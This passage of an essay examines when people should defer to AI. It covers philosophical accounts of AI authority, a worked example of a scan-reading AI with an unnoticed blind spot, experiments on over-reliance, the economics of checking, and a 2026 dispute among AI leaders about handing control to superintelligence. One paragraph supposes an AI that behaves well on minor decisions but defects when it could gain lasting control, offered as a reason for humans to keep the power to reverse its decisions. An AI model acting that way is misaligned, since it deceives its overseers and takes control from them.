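Both views assume that an AI can be an authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems are. Lange agrees, and points out that they already do work that people used to bring to experts, and that in some areas they make fewer errors. On this account, an AI counts as an authority if it is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Other philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and be able to explain its reasons, which many people doubt an AI can do. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, and sees this as a reason to reject the requirement.

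*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, by contrast, that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But a person who uses an AI skilfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. Patients, for example, should therefore ask whether to trust the doctor who uses the system, rather than the system alone.

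*Facing AI* also argues that ordinary people lack a reliable way to recognise which AI systems deserve trust, and that relying on these systems may keep people from developing their own understanding and expertise. Such reliance could also weaken public debate and make political power easier to misuse.

The dispute over whether AI systems understand matters less for deference than it seems to. A thermometer does not understand fever, but a parent who feels a child's forehead and disagrees with a good thermometer should usually trust the thermometer. Understanding matters more when conditions change. A nurse who knows how a thermometer works will distrust a reading taken just after a hot drink, which she could not have learned to do from its good record on ordinary readings.

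### A reliable system with an unknown blind spot

All these positions are easiest to accept when the AI is equally reliable on every kind of case. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and says whether each shows a tumour. Twenty of the patients have an old metal implant, and nobody has noticed that implants make the AI less accurate. It is wrong about 15 of those 20 scans and ten of the other 980, so it makes 25 errors in total. A doctor would be wrong about a tenth of the scans in each group, or 100 in total.

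If the errors are otherwise independent, the expected disagreements look like this:

| Scans | Disagreements | Doctor right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 without an implant | 106 | 9 | 97 |
| 20 with an implant | 14 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 22.5 | 97.5 |

Across all the scans, the doctor is right in fewer than one in five of her disagreements with the AI, so she should generally defer to it. The exception is when the patient has an implant, because she is almost always right in those cases.

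Under preemption she accepts every answer, and the hospital makes 25 errors instead of 100. But if she also stops reading the scans herself, nobody sees the disagreements that might have revealed that the AI misreads implants, and it will go on misreading them in every later batch. A defender of preemption could reply that the view concerns what she should believe, so she can still write down her own reading first for the hospital to compare with the AI's later.

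Lange's rule does no better at first, because none of the four situations clearly arises. The AI was tested on scans of this kind, it has no known bias, the doctor is not comparably reliable, and the implant is visible in the image, so she has no reason to think the AI overlooked it. Once follow-up examinations show that the AI's mistakes often involve implants, the rule requires her to stop deferring on those scans. If she reads those 20 herself, the total falls to about 12 errors.

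Staying alert can also add errors, because a doctor looking out for the AI's mistakes will be tempted to overrule it on ordinary scans too. If she did so on a random 30 of the 106 ordinary scans where they disagreed, she would add about 25 errors and double the total.

Calling the AI an authority does not help the doctor either, because under the definition Lange adopts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, something is an authority only within a particular domain. This AI is an authority on scans in general but not on scans with implants, and the doctor does not know to separate the two. The hybrid of doctor and AI does no better unless she understands enough about metal and imaging to become suspicious. In each case, the errors decrease when someone discovers where the AI fails.

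### How people rely on AI in experiments

Many people do not defer in the way any of these philosophers recommend. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used would almost always answer incorrectly.

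In one experiment, every answer the AI gave was wrong. Participants who could ask for its answer declined to answer 3% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had no AI. The drop was similar when the advice appeared automatically, from 35% to 1%.

In the experiments that didn't pay people for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. People with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as prompting answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

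Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the first experiment with these payments, people asked for advice slightly less often, and the share of right answers among those with AI rose from 10% to 17%. Those with AI still declined only 2% of the time and, judging from the average scores, lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it.

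Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and nobody told them which model they were using. Participants whose own chatbots usually answered film questions correctly had some reason to expect the same here. The researchers found that leading models often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all the ones they tried failed on the hardest. The experiments show how far people will follow an AI they have not tested, but not how often such trust goes wrong in daily life. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is good.

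In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, with a chatbot they could consult on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot argue for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants who had the chatbot consulted it on about half the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

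| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 80% overstates how much the wrong advice influenced people. The chatbot recommended the same wrong answer that people tend to give to these puzzles, and people without the chatbot got more than half of them wrong. Many who followed the advice would probably have given that answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

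The chatbot helped overall, even though it was wrong half the time. People got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% without it. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% right, well above 45.8% but far below the 95% they would score by copying every answer. With such an accurate system, people would lose more accuracy by not using its advice than by following its mistakes.

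The same data show why overriding an AI becomes harder to justify as systems improve. People rejected 7.3% of the right advice and 20.2% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Suppose these rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, and that people always find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice, which is a generous assumption. In 1,000 consultations with an AI that is right half the time, they would correct 101 errors and introduce about 37. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would correct 20 and introduce 66. Overriding introduces more errors than it corrects once the AI is right more than about 73% of the time.

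People became better at telling the AI's good advice from bad when Shaw and Nave paid them for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, up from 20.0%, but only 7.8% of the right advice. By the same calculation, overriding the AI would do more good than harm as long as it was right less than about 84% of the time. The experiment changed payment and feedback together, so it is unclear whether one or both helped. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

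Older research on advice found the opposite problem, that people give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. In the example where the adviser's typical error is 1 and the person's is 3, moving a third of the way would give a mean squared error of 4.1, compared with 1 for accepting the adviser's figure. Shaw and Nave also cite studies in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. So telling everyone to trust AI less would help some people and harm others.

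### What can justify trust

A track record is the most direct reason to trust a system, provided that it covers the same kind of question. If an AI makes no errors in 300 independent test cases, its error rate on cases like those is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But if about 2% of a hospital's scans are of patients with implants, a random sample of 300 would include only about six of them, so a good result might be almost no evidence of how well the AI reads those scans. Testing 50 scans from each group that might cause trouble would be more informative, though the testers would first have to realize that implants might be a problem.

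A model's track record goes out of date, because developers replace their models every few months and a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. A record from ordinary use is also weak evidence of how the model will perform against an opponent looking for its mistakes. A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another, so good results on medical questions do not justify trust in its legal advice.

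Independent verification can justify accepting an answer from a system with no track record. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes some work, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can check by multiplying them in a minute. Similarly, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and a laboratory test can check a proposed drug. A check is useful only if a wrong answer can fail it. A second AI often can't provide such a check, because models share many of their errors. Consistency checks can reveal some mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer, but passing them is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

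Checking is worth its cost when

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If an AI is wrong about 2% of contracts, each mistake costs £10,000, and a lawyer catches 80% of mistakes, having her review a contract saves £160 on average. It is worth paying her £100 per contract, but not £200. If a mistake would cost £10 million, the same review saves £160,000 on average and is worth either fee, even though the AI is just as reliable.

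When nobody can check an AI's answer beforehand, people can limit the damage by acting on it in a way they can undo. Suppose an AI recommends a new chemical for treating a city's water, and there is a 5% chance that it would cause 100 units of harm. Using it everywhere at once has an expected harm of 5 units. If the city tries it on a tenth of the supply first, and the trial has a 90% chance of revealing any problem, the expected harm is 0.05 × (10 + 0.1 × 90) = 0.95 units. The trial would delay the benefits for everyone else. It can also only reveal harm that appears while it is running, so it would give little protection against a disease that takes 30 years to develop.

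People have a reason to keep the power to reverse an AI's decisions even when its record is excellent. An AI whose goals differ from its users' might behave well on thousands of minor decisions and differently on one that gave it lasting control, just as a cashier who is scrupulous with £20 for ten years might still steal £2 million. Users could not tell this from the AI's record on the minor decisions.

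A decision to rely on an AI can also become harder to reverse over time. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors using AI during endoscopy, which found that repeated reliance on the system could weaken their diagnoses when they worked without it. A hospital that has not trained anyone to read scans for 20 years cannot simply switch its AI off. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes researchers who fear this happening across a whole society, with people approving decisions they no longer understand. Having doctors read some of the scans unaided would preserve their skill, and their disagreements with the AI would continue to expose blind spots.

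### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far people should defer to AI once it becomes superintelligent. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to such systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. As Mills describes the reasoning, if AI has clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. Supporters argue by analogy that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

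Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that this was his view. In his statement, published in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes governing from carrying out tasks and calls handing governance to AI a terrible idea. He writes that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it leads to better or faster decisions. He doubts this, but argues that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI."

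Amodei thinks automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. But he would consider limits where automation threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision. He also thinks people will want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

His earlier remarks supported his critics' reading. In February he had told *The New York Times* that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that his reply did not address those remarks. Mills also reports that he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. Axios stood by its story.

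Other leaders presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that AI should maximise human empowerment. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive level of capability. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

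The two sides' stated positions overlap a good deal. Amodei and Altman both oppose handing society's future to AI, and both run companies whose products increasingly work without help. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

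The comparison with driving is strongest where trust in an AI is easiest to justify. Crashes are easy to count, the evidence arrives quickly, and a city can take unsafe cars off the road. Economic policy provides much less feedback and is harder to undo. Amodei's objection to AI government would apply even if the feedback were perfect, because it does not depend on whether AI or people make better decisions. Comparing error rates can show whether an AI would reach a given goal more reliably than people would, but not how much people should value choosing the goal or making the decision themselves.

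People might also hand over control without deciding to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, gives an example in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that expresses his own views. If a company's AI systems do almost everything better than people, and human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to step aside. Competition could push the whole economy the same way. Ball rejects this future, but says many people in the industry think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

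*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who holds roughly that view. He said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists and feared human extinction more. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. Mowshowitz considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.
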